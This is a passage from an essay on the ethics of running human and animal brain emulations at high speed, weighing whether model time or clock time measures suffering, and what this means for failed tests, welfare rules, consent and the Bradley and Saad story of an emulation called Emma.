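A functionalist could still argue that speed doesn't matter because Simone's copies all run the same computation. Mogensen replies that the standard mathematical model of a computer lists the steps of a calculation but leaves out how long they take. Real thought happens in time, so he thinks we should not infer from this omission that duration is irrelevant to the mind. But much of the timing that a model of thought needs to include is relative, such as whether a hand moves soon enough to catch a ball. A uniformly scaled emulation preserves relative timing, so his reply doesn't show that absolute speed matters.

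Mogensen also looks for an account of felt duration that would explain why it should matter. He separates it from judged duration, which is only a belief about how much time has passed. Someone who has six minutes of pain but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake.

According to one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts run unusually fast compared with the events around us. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are faster relative to the outside world. The theory also implies that time would seem to pass normally for an emulation whose virtual world sped up as much as its thoughts did.

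On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Some evidence for frames comes from an experiment in which people watched a stream of lines that shifted briefly to one side and then the other. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within about 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. The brain seemed to have ended one frame and started another before the third shift.

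A thousandfold emulation would presumably have a thousand times as many frames per outside second. But Mogensen argues that the number of frames can't be the basic measure of pain, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible and would have no such number. He considers two other ways in which more frames could make a pain worse:

- A faster frame rate might reveal brief peaks in the pain. If its badness grows with the square of its intensity, a pain that alternates between 8 and 2 has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. In a uniformly scaled emulation, though, the peaks would speed up along with the frames, so it would notice no more of them than its original did.
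- Consciousness might switch off between frames. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, faster frames could fill the gaps and make the pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x. If we are conscious half the time, the limit is 2. To reach 1,000, we would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of our waking lives.

Even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time.

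### What happens during a pause

Clock time is an awkward measure for a digital emulation because a computer can slow the emulation down by waiting between steps. A machine that can run an emulation a thousand times faster than a brain computes each step in 100 nanoseconds. To run it at ordinary speed, the machine does the same work and then waits 99,900 nanoseconds before the next step.

If the emulation feels nothing while the machine is idle, the slow run contains as much pain as the fast one, and clock time and model time give the same comparison between them. If the idle time does count, a program paused overnight in the middle of a painful moment suffers until morning, which is hard to believe. Mogensen could say that short gaps count and long ones don't, but he would need a reason for choosing a particular cutoff. In a footnote, he allows that someone who accepts gaps in consciousness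 might deny that the runs contain different amounts of experience.

This makes model time the more natural measure for a conscious digital emulation. That doesn't mean we should measure pain by the number of calculations, because a programmer could double the number of updates by halving the time step without causing the emulated person more pain. A functionalist would have to count something that belongs to the copied brain, such as spikes or simulated seconds.

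Lee's view is more unsettling because it leaves us with no good measure. He thinks experience consists of brief units, each presenting a short stretch of events at once, such as a few notes of a tune. A unit can present something as long or short, but a series of units has no felt length of its own. Suppose time passes twice as fast for one person as for another, and both have five minutes of equally intense pain. Their pains match at every moment, so Lee concludes that neither pain is intrinsically longer.

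The same reasoning applies to one ordinary person. Lee argues that clock time is no part of what an experience is like, so five minutes of steady pain is the same in quality as fifteen. The two differ only in how long the pain later seems to have lasted. But this later impression can't be what makes a long pain worse, because a drug that made someone forget a painful operation wouldn't make the pain harmless. Lee accepts that his view may leave us with no justification for preferring shorter pains. Many readers will see this as a reason to doubt that experience consists of such units.

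Animals don't provide a test case for speeds this high. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used 13 measures, including reaction times, to estimate that normal rates of subjective experience differ between species by a factor of at most 100. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be far outside that range.

Someone who finds Mogensen's argument convincing might still be cautious. If there is a 10% chance that model time is the right measure, the expected badness of an hour of pain at a thousandfold speed-up is

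0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ 101 hours

If there is also a 50% chance that the emulation is conscious, the figure is about 50 hours. Some philosophers distrust such calculations because a theory that involves very large numbers can dominate the result even if it is probably wrong. But the precaution is a small burden for an operator deciding how quickly to stop a test.

### What a failed test might contain

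The choice of measure affects deliberate tests and accidents differently. A planned test usually lasts a fixed amount of model time, while an accident lasts until someone notices it:

| Painful event | Counted in clock time | Counted in model time |
|---|---|---|
| Planned one-hour test, ordinary speed | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Planned one-hour test, 1,000 times faster | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour |
| Fault that lasts an hour outside, ordinary speed | 1 hour | 1 hour |
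| Fault that lasts an hour outside, 1,000 times faster | 1 hour | about 42 days |

Speed never makes a planned test worse, and by clock time it makes the test much better, but accidents are a danger. If an operator takes ten seconds to notice that an emulation is in distress and stop it, the emulation will have been in distress for two hours and 47 minutes of model time. If engineers try 200 settings of a learning rule for a minute each, they create about four and a half months of model time in an afternoon, and most of the settings may be wrong.

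Some failures would probably hurt no one. In comments that appear on MacSurfer, Sandberg says that activity like an epileptic seizure suggests an emulation isn't conscious, as it would in an animal, but that by then the model is getting close enough to a real brain to be worrying. It would be worse if a mind were coherent enough to be frightened but too damaged to explain what was wrong.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how a company might develop such a mind. In their story, set in 2080, the company builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of people, much as Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains. Emma spends the equivalent of several million years in a barely coherent state, then passes through one that resembles dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, engineers test whether her goals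 are safe. They deceive her, isolate her, stage bereavements and erase her memory when she makes the wrong choice. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years but just under two years outside. Fitting it into the same period at a thousandfold speed-up would require at least 5,000 copies running at once.

Bradley and Saad offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast. They list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including causing her to suffer, brainwashing her and deleting her copies. The company could not easily justify the deletions as self-defence, because many of the copies were too confused to threaten anyone and the company had created the danger itself. Much of the same treatment could occur in tests of sanity, because engineers would have to try out faulty versions and put working ones under stress.

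### Rules written for ordinary speed

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. People should assume that an emulation may have any mental capacity its original had, and treat it accordingly. His talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) applies this to laboratories. An experiment that is too painful to perform on a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one, and he favors caution because nobody can be certain.

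This rule doesn't require solving the problem of consciousness first, but it doesn't specify whether to measure time in real time or model time. A laboratory that checks its mice once a day would, by analogy, check its emulated mice once a day too. At a thousandfold speed-up, 2.7 years of model time would pass between checks, longer than most laboratory mice live. Anyone who applies the rule to a fast emulation therefore has to convert every time limit into model time, including those for food, rest, isolation and pain.

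Sandberg has also suggested giving virtual painkillers to emulated animals, since engineers who could build a brain capable of suffering should know how to switch off its pain. That could make many experiments kinder at any speed. It wouldn't help test whether a person stays sane under distress, because a person who can't feel distress would be a different test subject.

BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to switch off a human patient, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might therefore end up with many emulated patients who need expensive computers and have no realistic hope of a cure. If the program kept running at a thousand times brain speed while a committee spent a weekend discussing a case, the patient would be ill for another five and a half years of model time. The laboratory could pause the program to give the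 committee more time, but a permanent pause is hard to distinguish from death, so it would also need a rule about when to resume.

An emulation that dies and is restored from a saved copy undergoes a less complete kind of death. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's example of an emulation that dies and comes back without its memories since the last backup. If the backup is an hour old and the emulation was running a thousand times faster than a brain, it loses about 42 days of its life. Restoring an emulation may still be the kindest response to a breakdown, but it doesn't undo what the emulation suffered before then.

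According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has also asked whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can take part in ordinary society. For a fast emulation, this would be a right to slow down, which would relieve much of the loneliness that high speed causes.

Consent is another safeguard, and Bostrom and Shulman think no AI that can give informed consent should have to work without it. They also warn that consent isn't enough, since a developer could design a mind to agree to anything. An emulation's original might agree to a trial before the scan, but the copy has to live through it. After a century of model time, or about five weeks outside, the copy may no longer share the original's reasons for agreeing. It would need a way to withdraw immediately, without waiting for a human to answer a message.

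Bostrom and Shulman also propose something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to inspect private computers. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports any abuse and then discards its other memories of the visit. The inspector would have to run at a similar speed to a fast emulation to follow what was happening to it.

The simplest precaution is to run early tests at ordinary speed, where clock time and model time agree and people have time to react. If the scaling argument holds, these tests would reveal the same breakdowns as fast ones. But testing whether someone stays sane for a century would take a century. Engineers who wanted the answer sooner would have to run the emulation fast without knowing whether most of that century would be bearable. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating minds like Emma until they have resolved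 the ethical problems.
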